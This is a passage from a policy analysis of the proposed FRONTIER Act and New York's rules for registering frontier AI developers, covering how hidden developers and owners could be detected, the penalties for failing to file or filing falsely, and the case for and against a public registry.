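A developer could also cross the threshold of 10^26 operations without noticing, because the bill counts later fine-tuning along with the original training. If a company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then used another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, it would have a frontier model even though neither stage reached 10^26. Epoch counts only publicly known models, so a company could avoid attention by not announcing its model.

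### Chips and rented computing

Developing a secret model still requires chips, but chip sales records often name a company other than the developer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, so Nvidia's invoices would name the cloud provider. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes many of its figures for developers as "substantially uncertain" because developers rarely disclose which chips they have.

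There is also plenty of computing power that the well-known laboratories don't use. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The frontier training run in the earlier example needed 29,000 chips for a hundred days. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* puts sales through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, so such a run would occupy roughly one chip in 700.

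The cloud provider knows who is renting 29,000 chips, but the Under Secretary could not compel it to say, and it probably couldn't volunteer the information. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally bars companies that sell computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process or the customer's consent. Subpoena power would probably help more here than anywhere else in the search for unregistered developers. Even then, a developer could split its training among several providers or rent through a reseller, so that no provider saw the whole run.

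In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have partly addressed this problem for foreign customers. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalised the rule by December 2026. The identity checks rest on an order from Trump's first term, but Trump has revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the training reports.

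A newer rule covers some of the same activity. In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based in China or other restricted countries, or whose ultimate parent is. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold for a large amount equals about 750 H100s. At the chip speed used earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule should cover any Chinese company that rents enough chips abroad to train a frontier model.

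The rule also makes the industry ask about ownership. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks whether its customers have direct or indirect owners from restricted countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027.

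The same department would hold these records and the AI registry, although the FRONTIER Act does not provide for sharing them. The rule behind them also might not survive. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside export rules, and that it had supported a bill to expand its authority. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules had always prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A court might well be sceptical of that claim. Even if the rule survives, it would not reveal an American developer that rents its chips in Virginia.

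### Power, fundraising and people

A data centre is hard to hide, and Epoch AI uses permit data to track the construction and power use of the largest ones. But 29,000 chips need only about 40 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, and a site that size could easily be missing from Epoch's list. Epoch had concentrated on the biggest sites, and estimated that its list covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Power use also identifies only the building, which the developer may share with other tenants.

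Fundraising notices are a useful filter for finding developers that should have registered. A private company that sells shares under the SEC's most common exemption must file a Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The form is public and lists the amount raised and the names of directors and executives, but not the investors. It also includes a revenue range, which the company may decline to disclose. An official who searched for technology companies that had raised $1 billion or more would get a fairly short list. The search would miss a retailer that paid for its model out of ordinary profits, a laboratory funded by a parent company, and a company that raised its money abroad or under an exemption that requires no form.

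Employees are probably the best source on an unreleased model, because dozens of them would know how large the training run was. The bill does little to encourage them to report violations. It would create a confidential channel for anyone to report a critical safety incident, but a missing registration doesn't count as one, and the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. New York's labour law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, so an engineer there would be safer writing to the DFS office than to the Under Secretary.

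Customers and competitors could also report a developer that hasn't registered. A business can check the published list before it signs a contract, and a competitor that has paid the fee has an incentive to report one that hasn't. Neither would see a model used only in-house, but because of the federal revenue test, most developers required to register will have customers for some product or service.

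Enforcement would therefore seldom depend on discovering an unknown company. A dispute is more likely with a well-known company that claims to fall just below the threshold, for instance by putting its largest model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations. No public source could settle such a dispute. The developer holds the training logs and accounts that could, and the Under Secretary could only ask for them.

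### Checking that the owners are real

Suppose a private developer with one billion shares lists its owners as three well-known investors and an unfamiliar LLC. An official would want to know whether anyone is missing from the list and who owns or controls the LLC.

The share ledger, which a Delaware corporation has to keep, contains most of the information needed to find missing owners. The official would look for any holder with 50 million shares or more, then sort the smaller holders by address and manager. A set of SPVs that each held just under 5 percent would stand out if they shared an address. The official would need access to the ledger, but could then do this in an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

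The ledger shows who holds the shares but not what rights they have. The official would need the investor agreements to learn who can appoint a director, block a sale or see confidential plans. These agreements also give an address for formal notices, which may well be that of a fund's real manager.

An official tracing the LLC's owners would start with public records. Delaware's filings won't name its members, but if the LLC raised money from several investors, it may have filed its own Form D, which names the people running it. Most professional fund managers must also file a Form ADV with the SEC, listing each private fund they manage and the share of it that belongs to non-US persons. These forms can lead the official from an unfamiliar name to a manager, and sometimes show that most of the money is foreign. They do not name the investors, so the official would have to ask the manager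 who they are. A rich family that invests through its own office usually files neither form.

If the chain of owners ends with an individual, an identity check like the one the UK now requires would catch an invented name but not a nominee.

Other agencies have information that could help expose a missing or false filing. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which is chaired by the Treasury and includes Commerce, reviews foreign investments for security risks and can ask detailed questions about an investor's backers. Its files are confidential, and the FRONTIER Act sets up no way for the registry to consult them. The files would also have gaps, because a state-backed investor with a passive 6 percent stake usually does not have to notify the committee.

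Banks could help more with the LLC than with the developer. In the UK and the EU, banks must report mismatches they find between their own information and the official ownership register. American banks have no such duty towards any registry. Even if they did, they would have little to report about the developer, because they generally only have to identify owners with at least 25 percent. But the LLC's bank should know who the LLC's main owners are.

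A false filing is hardest to discover when the developer believes it is true. For example, an investor could hold 6 percent of the developer in its own name but privately agree to pass the profits to someone else. The developer's files would not reveal the agreement, so an investigator would have to follow the money through bank records, which requires a subpoena and often another country's help.

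### What the Treasury's deletion takes away

FinCEN's ownership register would have been most useful for identifying the owners of an unknown LLC. Most large developers and many funds were exempt, but a small LLC set up by an individual or family had to name its owners until the Treasury exempted American companies.

FinCEN plans to delete US persons' records and will use identity documents to find them, as Aschettino explains in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. If a foreigner used a foreign passport to report owning an American LLC, the record may therefore stay in the database, but it will slowly become useless because the LLC has no duty to update it. The record of a foreigner who lives in the United States and filed with a state driving licence could be deleted by mistake.

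The registrar could not have searched this data freely. The Corporate Transparency Act limited federal access to national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, including civil cases. It also let banks use the data, with a customer's consent, to check the customer's ownership, and let bank supervisors and tax officials use it for their own work. The registrar could probably have used the data to investigate a suspected false filing, but not to check every AI filing routinely. Commerce would first have needed an access agreement with FinCEN. State law enforcement agencies needed a court's authorisation, and nobody could have published what they found.

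So the deletion removes a useful lead in particular investigations, but the registry could not have used it every day. The FBI can use subpoenas and banks' records instead, but the Under Secretary would have neither.

### Megaspeed

A company's ownership can remain unclear for a long time, even when investigators have far more power than the Under Secretary would. One example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspected of helping Chinese companies get Nvidia chips they could not legally buy. Megaspeed is not an AI developer and would not have to register.

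Megaspeed's origins were not especially well hidden. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up a unit in Singapore. The unit then bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties* identifies Megaspeed's controlling shareholder as Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who also ran it. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

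The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed the chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took the lead, in late 2025 according to Lau and colleagues. Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on November 23, 2026, at least 22 months after the inquiry began.

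BIS listed the seven companies because it concluded that they posed a significant risk of diverting advanced computing products, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The listing was not a finding that they had diverted any, or that a Chinese company or government owned them. Neither department had announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

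The claims about Alice Huang are even less settled. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. But officials disagreed about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China has called the accusation "groundless" (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

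Related companies with different names made the case harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Nvidia had been selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports comments by Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that Megaspeed had kept buying chips after Nvidia cut it off, and asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. Commerce later blacklisted both, along with other companies. An AI registry that checked only the exact names on a form could also miss related companies.

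Tracing an owner probably takes less time than the Megaspeed case suggests. Some of the delay was by choice, since Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the blacklist for months and that Commerce controlled the decision. Investigators were also building a criminal case about where chips had gone, which is much harder than checking a shareholder list. But although they could get a supplier's sales records and visit the company with local police, the public still has no official account of who was behind Megaspeed. An Under Secretary who received a doubtful filing from a developer with a similar owner could do little more than write to the contact on the form.

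## What would happen to a developer that failed to file or filed falsely?

A developer that failed to register or lied about its owners would face fines that are small for a company of its size. It might also face a court order to stop running its models, which would be far more serious. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, sets a penalty of $10,000 for each day that a large frontier developer works on a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The same penalty applies to false information and late payment of the fee. New York's equivalent penalty is $1,000 a day, according to the State Senate's text of section 1428.

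The table lists these fines with the bill's two heavier ones. A developer at the federal spending threshold spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, and one at the threshold for very large developers spends $3.3 billion.

| Penalty | Per day | Per year | Share of $333 million | Share of $3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, registration | $1,000 | $365,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| FRONTIER Act, registration (section 4(k)) | $10,000 | $3.65 million | 1.1% | 0.1% |
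| FRONTIER Act, breach of section 4 (section 4(j)) | Up to $1 million | Up to $365 million | 110% | 11% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order (section 8) | Up to $10 million | Up to $3.65 billion | 1,100% | 110% |

The registration fine is also small compared with those in other AI bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

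### Would the fines deter anyone?

The fines would not deter an investor determined to stay hidden, because the investor could reimburse the developer for them. An investor who owned 5 percent of a private developer worth $20 billion would have a $1 billion stake. The federal fine would come to about 0.4 percent of that stake a year, less than the 2 percent that many fund managers charge their investors.

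The total fine would also be limited because the government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to extend that deadline for a fraud the government had been slow to discover. A developer that hid an owner for ten years would therefore probably owe at most five years of fines, or about $18 million.

In New York, a developer that filed a month late, on February 1, 2027, would owe a fine of at most $31,000. Filing late wouldn't save it the fee, because the DFS office can also charge it an amount equal to the fee it owes. But the fine for a full year is only slightly more than the $300,000 that a thorough search for indirect owners might cost, so a developer might reasonably skip the search and risk the fine.

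Most developers would probably file anyway. A company that needs to borrow billions of dollars usually has to promise its lenders that it is obeying the law, and its competitors would notice if its name was missing from the published list. These pressures work well against a failure to file, which is easy to see. They do much less to prevent false filings, because a developer that lies about its owners still appears on the list. A larger fine would be most useful against false filings, since it would have to make up for the low chance of getting caught.

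### Which federal penalty applies?

The bill may already contain a larger fine. Section 4(j) allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation against a frontier developer that "violates this section", and counts each day as a separate violation. The registration requirement, in section 4(k), is part of the same section. But section 4(k) also has its own penalty of $10,000 a day, and the bill does not specify how the two penalties interact.

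The government would have a good textual argument for the larger penalty. The drafters wrote "this subsection" when they meant only the registration rules, as in the clause on fees, so "this section" presumably means all of section 4. They also knew how to make a remedy exclusive, because they made section 8 the "exclusive means" of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but they put no such language in section 4(k). The July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office slightly supports the government's reading, since it lists registration among section 4's requirements and then gives a penalty of up to $1 million a day without mentioning the smaller one. But summaries often leave out details, and a court would give this one little weight.

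The developer would reply that a specific rule normally prevails over a general one, a principle the Supreme Court applied in *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012). If the $1 million penalty already covered registration, Congress would have had little reason to add a $10,000 one. The government could answer that a fixed penalty is useful because nobody has to argue about how serious the violation was. That would explain the smaller penalty, though it seems strange that Congress would want it alongside a discretionary $1 million penalty.

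The developer could also point to New York's law, whose registration penalty applies "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the same article. The federal clause closely resembles New York's but omits this phrase. Courts are also reluctant to impose a heavy penalty when a statute is unclear, and under the government's reading, a developer that paid its fee one day late could owe $1 million.

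The $10,000 penalty probably applies instead of the larger one. Congress could settle the question with one sentence, ideally keeping the small fine for late paperwork and applying the large one to deliberate concealment.

### Why an injunction would matter more

Section 4(j) also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, an order to comply with section 4. The two clauses don't conflict on this point, because section 4(k) doesn't mention injunctions. A court could easily decide that the specific fine in 4(k) replaces the general fine in 4(j) but leaves the power to issue injunctions intact.

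A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day. If a judge ordered it to stop operating its models until it registered, it would lose more revenue in one day than it would pay in seven years of fines. Filing the form would end the shutdown, so any sensible company would file quickly.

A judge probably wouldn't start by shutting the developer down. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the US Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the required pollution permit. The trial judge told the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue, and the Supreme Court held that he had the discretion to do so. An unregistered developer would likely get similar treatment, with perhaps two weeks to file. Section 8 removes much of this discretion for emergency orders by dropping the usual requirement to show irreparable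 harm, which Section 4 keeps.

Even a mild order would make a large difference, because a company that ignores it is in contempt of court. The judge could then fine the company $1 million a day, double the fine every week, or order the shutdown after all, regardless of the $10,000 figure in the bill.

The injunction would be less effective against a false filing. A court can order a developer to name an owner only if someone has shown that the owner exists, and the Under Secretary would have little power to investigate.

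### Who could sue, and who decides?

The Under Secretary could not fine anyone. Only the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could sue, and a federal court would decide the case. An Under Secretary who found a developer that had not filed would have to persuade the Justice Department to spend time on a claim that might be worth a few hundred thousand dollars.

State attorneys general are supposed to provide backup enforcement, but they would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue. If the Under Secretary never issued any, the states would have no clear way to opt in, and a developer could ask a court to dismiss their lawsuits. Changing "may" to "shall" would fix this by requiring the Under Secretary to issue the regulations.

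Even states that opted in would face limits under section 4(j). They would normally have to notify federal officials before suing, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. A U.S. Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could sue it and then delay the case. These limits apply to lawsuits under section 4(j), and section 4(k) does not repeat them, so a state that sued only for the $10,000 fine could argue that they did not apply to its lawsuit.

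New York's procedure is simpler because the DFS office can impose the fine itself after giving the developer notice and a hearing. The developer can then challenge the decision in state court. Section 1428 doesn't provide for injunctions, but the state's Attorney General can use section 63(12) of the Executive Law to ask a court to stop a business from persistently acting illegally. Working on a frontier model every day without having filed a statement would seem to qualify.

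The New York Attorney General can also seek the RAISE Act's general penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are mainly for failing to publish safety documents or report incidents, so they might not cover a missing disclosure statement. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would charge the same amounts per day, and PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. It isn't clear whether the daily penalties would apply to a missing statement.

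Trahan's planned revision of the federal bill would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That power would help with missing or false filings only if the final text mentioned registration, because a list of shareholders is not a safeguard in the ordinary sense.

### Honest mistakes

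The federal bill is harsher on mistakes about owners than about safety. A false statement in a developer's safety-related transparency reports is a violation only if the developer made it knowingly, and the bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither protection applies to the disclosure statement. Anyone who "submits false information" there owes $10,000 a day, even for an arithmetic error.

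A developer that left out an investor with 5.1 percent because its lawyers had used an old share count would owe $2 million if it noticed the error 200 days later. If it learned of a sale between two investors three weeks after it happened, it would owe $210,000 for missing the same-day deadline to renew. A judge would have little room to reduce either sum, since the bill fixes the amount instead of setting a maximum. The developer would have to rely on the Attorney General to drop the case or settle it.

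New York's wording is more sensible. It fines a developer for each day that it "fails to correct false information", so one that fixes a mistake as soon as it discovers it can argue that it owes nothing. The Corporate Transparency Act explicitly protected anyone who voluntarily corrected an inaccurate report within 90 days of filing it. Congress could copy that rule for AI developers without weakening the penalties for developers that lie.

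A developer could also argue in its defense that the bill does not define "beneficially own". In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court threw out a fine because the agency had not given the company fair warning of how it interpreted its own rules. If the Under Secretary published no definition, a developer that had chosen a reasonable one would have a decent chance of avoiding the fine.

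### Deliberate lies

The general federal law on false statements, section 1001 of the criminal code, is a much greater threat to a liar than the bill's own penalty. It would cover an executive or a lawyer who submitted a list of owners they knew was false, and they could face up to five years in prison. Fines can normally reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

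Prosecutors would have to prove that the person lied knowingly and willfully about something material, meaning something that could influence a decision by the agency. A lie about owners would probably qualify, since a false list could persuade officials not to ask further questions and courts have interpreted materiality broadly. A defence lawyer might still argue that no such lie could be material, because the Under Secretary makes no decision based on who the owners are. Prosecutors would have an easier job if the bill said what officials are supposed to do with the owners' names.

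New York also makes it a crime to offer a false document for filing, and the crime is a felony if the person intended to defraud the state. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify the filing. That officer would find it harder to blame a junior employee and would have a strong personal reason to ask where the list came from.

### Owners who refuse to identify themselves

Both registration penalties fall on the developer. If a fund owned 8 percent of a developer and refused to reveal who was behind it, the fund would break neither law, but the developer might owe $10,000 a day for an incomplete statement. However, an owner who lied to the developer, knowing the lie would end up in the filing, could be prosecuted for causing a false statement.

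British companies have stronger powers. A company can send a notice to anyone it believes to be a significant owner, and a warning if it gets no answer within a month. After another month it can freeze the shares, so that the owner cannot vote them, sell them or collect dividends. A court can eventually order their sale. Ignoring the notice is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison.

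British boards use powers of this kind and sometimes misuse them. In *Eclairs v. JKX Oil & Gas* (2015), the directors of a listed oil company had stopped two shareholders who together held about 39 percent of the shares from voting, on the grounds that their answers about ownership were inadequate. The UK Supreme Court ruled against the directors because their real aim had been to win the votes at the annual meeting. An American version should therefore let a court lift the freeze quickly.

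Without a new law, developers would have to rely on contracts to learn who owns their investors. A developer could require each new investor to identify the owners behind it and to accept a loss of voting rights if it refused. Existing investors are harder to bind, because a Delaware company generally cannot impose new limits on the transfer of shares it has already issued unless their holders agree. The five-year look-back is harder still to enforce, because a former owner has no shares left to restrict.

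### Developers with no presence in the United States

The bill does not require a foreign developer to have an office or legal representative in the United States. To sue a developer that has neither, the government would first have to deliver the lawsuit abroad. In China, that means going through an official channel under an international treaty, which often takes a year or more.

The court would then need jurisdiction, which a foreign company that sells model access to thousands of American customers would find hard to contest. A company that only posts its weights online for anyone to download has a better argument that it hasn't targeted the United States. The Supreme Court's decision in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) probably gives Congress more room to bring such companies into federal court, but the bill doesn't use it.

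Winning the case might achieve little, because courts in one country generally refuse to collect another country's fines. The government could seize any money the developer had in American bank accounts or any payments from American customers. An injunction would again be more useful, because under federal court rules it also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the developer break it. An American cloud company that ran the model on the developer's behalf would probably have to stop, but a company that had downloaded the weights and ran its own copy probably would not.

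In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. To impose such a ban, the department must find that a company linked to a foreign adversary poses an undue security risk, and a missing form would not be enough to justify that finding. But the department could use this power against a developer it already distrusted, and whether the developer had registered might not matter much to the decision.

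A simple improvement would be to require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. The EU's AI Act already requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there.

### What other regulators have actually used

Severe penalties for hiding owners are common, but regulators have seldom imposed them.

| Regime | Penalties available | Known use |
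|---|---|---|
| US Corporate Transparency Act | About $600 a day; up to two years in prison | No announced penalties |
| UK, people with significant control | Up to two years in prison; frozen shares | Few prosecutions; companies do the freezing themselves |
| UK, overseas entities that own land | Up to £2,500 a day; block on selling the land | Some fines; the block applies automatically |
| US, SEC reports by large shareholders | Civil fines; court orders | 34 people and companies charged in one 2014 sweep, 23 in one 2024 sweep |

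The CTA's penalties applied only to willful violations, and two months after the main filing deadline the Treasury promised not to enforce them against Americans. FinCEN does not appear to have announced any fines for missing or false reports, so it is unclear whether a penalty of $600 a day would have deterred anyone.

For years the UK relied on criminal penalties to enforce its register, a poor fit because few prosecutors want to take a company to court over a form. The first person convicted of a false filing, Kevin Brewer, had reported himself. Since May 2024 the registrar has been able to impose fines of up to £10,000 without going to court, which is closer to New York's approach.

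The UK's register of overseas entities shows that a regulator can collect far less in fines than the law allows. About 12,900 entities had missed the deadline in early 2023. At £2,500 a day each, they could have owed £32 million a day, although some had probably dissolved or sold their land. Companies House has never collected anything close to that. Blocking unregistered entities from selling land probably did more to make owners register, because the land registries apply the block without anyone having to sue.

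The SEC has the best record of routine enforcement. Every few years it charges a group of people and companies with filing late reports of large stakes and insiders' trades. In 2014, 33 of the 34 charged agreed to pay a total of $2.6 million, an average of about $79,000. In 2024, the 23 charged paid more than $3.8 million, an average of about $165,000. These fines make late filing embarrassing and mildly expensive, which is probably enough to get forgetful investors to file on time.

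Fixed fines are far too small when secrecy is worth a lot. In January 2025 the SEC sued Elon Musk for disclosing his Twitter stake 11 days late in 2022, and alleged that the delay let him underpay for additional shares by at least $150 million. A fine of $165,000 would be about 0.1 percent of that amount. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by tying fines to revenue. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, although it does not appear to have fined one by early December 2026.

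In practice, regulators have relied on modest civil fines, like New York's, and restrictions that take effect without a lawsuit. Neither American law includes such a restriction, because nobody stands between a developer and its own models the way a land registry stands between a seller and a buyer. Cloud companies would be the nearest equivalent. If Congress barred them from renting large amounts of computing power to any developer that had failed to register as required, most developers would lose far more than $10,000 a day by not registering.

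## Should there be such a registry, and should it be public?

A list of large developers with emergency contacts is easy to justify, but a list of their owners is harder, and hardly anyone has tried. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions a "public registry of filed developers" but gives no reason for it and doesn't mention owners. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states the legislature's intent "to create more transparency", which would justify almost any disclosure. Most of the arguments on either side therefore come from debates about model registries, company ownership or AI regulation in general.

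### The case for a registry

Governments should know who the frontier developers are, and how to reach them, before something goes wrong. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly made a version of this argument for models in 2023, and it applies at least as well to companies. The United States already does this for food. After the September 11 attacks, Congress worried that terrorists might contaminate the food supply, so in 2002 it required food factories and warehouses to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Domestic facilities must also name an emergency contact. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, without notice if the risk were imminent enough, but the order would have no effect until it reached somebody who could switch the model off.

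Sceptics can fairly point out that Commerce can already telephone OpenAI or Google, and that a junior employee could compile a list of developers in an afternoon. But that list would go out of date, and nobody on it would have agreed to answer calls at night. The bill requires three contacts, but none of them has to be reachable at night or have the authority to stop a model. Adding those requirements would probably do more for public safety than the whole ownership clause.

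A registry would also help officials identify which companies owe the bill's other duties, though they could manage without one. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and regularly send the Under Secretary summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An official checking for missing summaries needs a list of the companies that should send them, and New York needs one to know whom to bill. But these duties bind a developer whether or not it registers. California imposes similar duties without requiring registration, and the European Commission sent its first information requests without having published its list of models.

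A less obvious benefit of a registry is that, by registering, a company concedes it is a large frontier developer. If the government later sued it over a missing audit, the company would struggle to argue that it had spent only $900 million and so didn't qualify.

The national security argument is that a foreign government with a large stake in a developer could press for early access to its models, or for technical information that the developer would never sell. Senator Blackburn seems to have a related worry, since her office's draft puts its public registry of foreign AI developers next to a foreign agent registration requirement. Competition officials have a similar interest in investors who own parts of several rival developers.

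The filings would show them very little of this, however. Among today's large developers, only OpenAI would name anyone whose identity is informative, and the known sovereign stakes appear to be below 5 percent. The security argument is therefore a weak defence of section 4(k) as written. It supports a different form, with questions about each owner's nationality, stake size and access to confidential information.

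Finally, people may have a right to know who controls such an important technology. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, praised the bill's audits and disclosures for keeping "Congress, courts, and the American people" informed (*What They're Saying*, Rep. Trahan's office). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, though this doesn't show that they would support a shareholder list.

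The problem with this argument is that share ownership often doesn't match control. Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust together have most of the power over the company but hold hardly any of the shares that a 5 percent rule would count. Anthropic's ownership form would be blank, which could mislead readers into thinking that nobody in particular was in charge.

The argument is stronger for investigations after the fact. Nobody can know today which investor will matter in 2031. If a developer caused a disaster that year, investigators would want to know who had owned it in the years before, and a record from the time would be cheaper and more reliable than a reconstruction. The two county prosecutors suing over FinCEN's deletion make the same point about ordinary companies. The developer's own share ledger would supply part of the history, but not the names of the people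 behind a fund that had since closed.

### The case against

One objection to the registry is that it might just be paperwork, because there are few frontier developers and most are well known. This is largely true of Google and Meta. A registry is more useful for a developer that has grown quickly with little publicity, or whose owners the press hasn't identified. But the bill's size thresholds exclude many of these companies, so it collects forms mostly from the developers the public already knows most about. The objection is a better reason to extend the registry to smaller developers than to abandon it.

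Opponents of licensing have a more serious worry, which is that a registry could become a licence. The FDA's food registry began as a list, but in 2011 Congress let the agency suspend a factory's registration if its food had a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. A suspended factory may not sell food in the United States. The agency first used this power in 2012, against a peanut butter maker in New Mexico linked to a salmonella outbreak. When Sam Altman asked the Senate in 2023 to consider licensing powerful AI models, critics such as Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, warned that strict controls would concentrate power in the companies that already had it.

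The example also supports the other side, because the FDA needed an act of Congress to get this power, the power covers only dangerous food, and few people would want to take it away. Congress could also license AI developers without a registry. The bill's emergency orders already come close to the FDA's power, although they expire after 45 or 90 days and the developer can demand a hearing. The bigger danger is that an official would turn registration into licensing without a new law, as Chinese regulators did. Congress could prevent this by making registration statements take effect on filing.

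The thresholds will also become outdated, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argued about compute. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but warned that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work." Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. The frontier training run that costs $140 million today would cost $35 million in four years. Developers would still not have to register until they spent $1 billion, so the run would cost 3.5% of the threshold, compared with 14% today.

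An outdated threshold does less harm in a registry than in a licensing system, because a harmless company that has to register only has to fill in a form. Leaving out a dangerous company is the worse mistake, which is an argument for letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

Owners also object that a public registry could endanger them. A 5 percent stake in a $20 billion developer is worth $1 billion, and a published list of people with that much money could attract extortionists or people who hate AI. The UK lets owners at serious risk of violence apply to keep their details off its public register. An AI registry could do the same, but would need to less often, because the American forms don't ask for owners' home addresses or dates of birth, and most of the listed owners would be companies, funds or foundations. The individuals would mainly be founders, who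 tend to be well known already.

Investors could also avoid the list altogether by buying slightly less than 5 percent of a developer. If the developer were worth $20 billion, buying 4.9 percent instead of 5 would reduce the investment by only $20 million, and the investor might keep the same board seat and access to the developer's plans. To prevent this, the form should ask about board seats and information rights at any size of stake. Investors and developers are less likely to go abroad, since the bill covers foreign developers that sell to Americans, and moving a laboratory's engineers and chips overseas would be much harder than filing a short form.

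The last objection is that a federal registry could duplicate state filings. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Illinois's SB 315, like New York's law, requires large developers to keep an ownership filing up to date with a state agency, so a federal filing could be the third. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions.

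Ownership filings could account for hardly any of this. If ten developers each spent $300,000 a year on a thorough search for indirect owners, the total over ten years would be $30 million, or 0.005 percent of $600 billion. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. The objection is stronger on duplication, since officials would learn almost nothing new from a second copy of the same form. Commerce could share one filing with New York and Illinois, and the states could ask for anything else they wanted.

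### Who should be able to see it?

Someone could reasonably support a registry but oppose making it public. Four designs seem plausible, and the first two match the two readings of the FRONTIER Act's unclear publication clause.

| Design | Journalists and researchers | Rival developers | Regulators | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public list with owners | See everything except contacts | Learn of new entrants and their backers | See everything, and get corrections from readers | Learn which investors to hack, impersonate or threaten |
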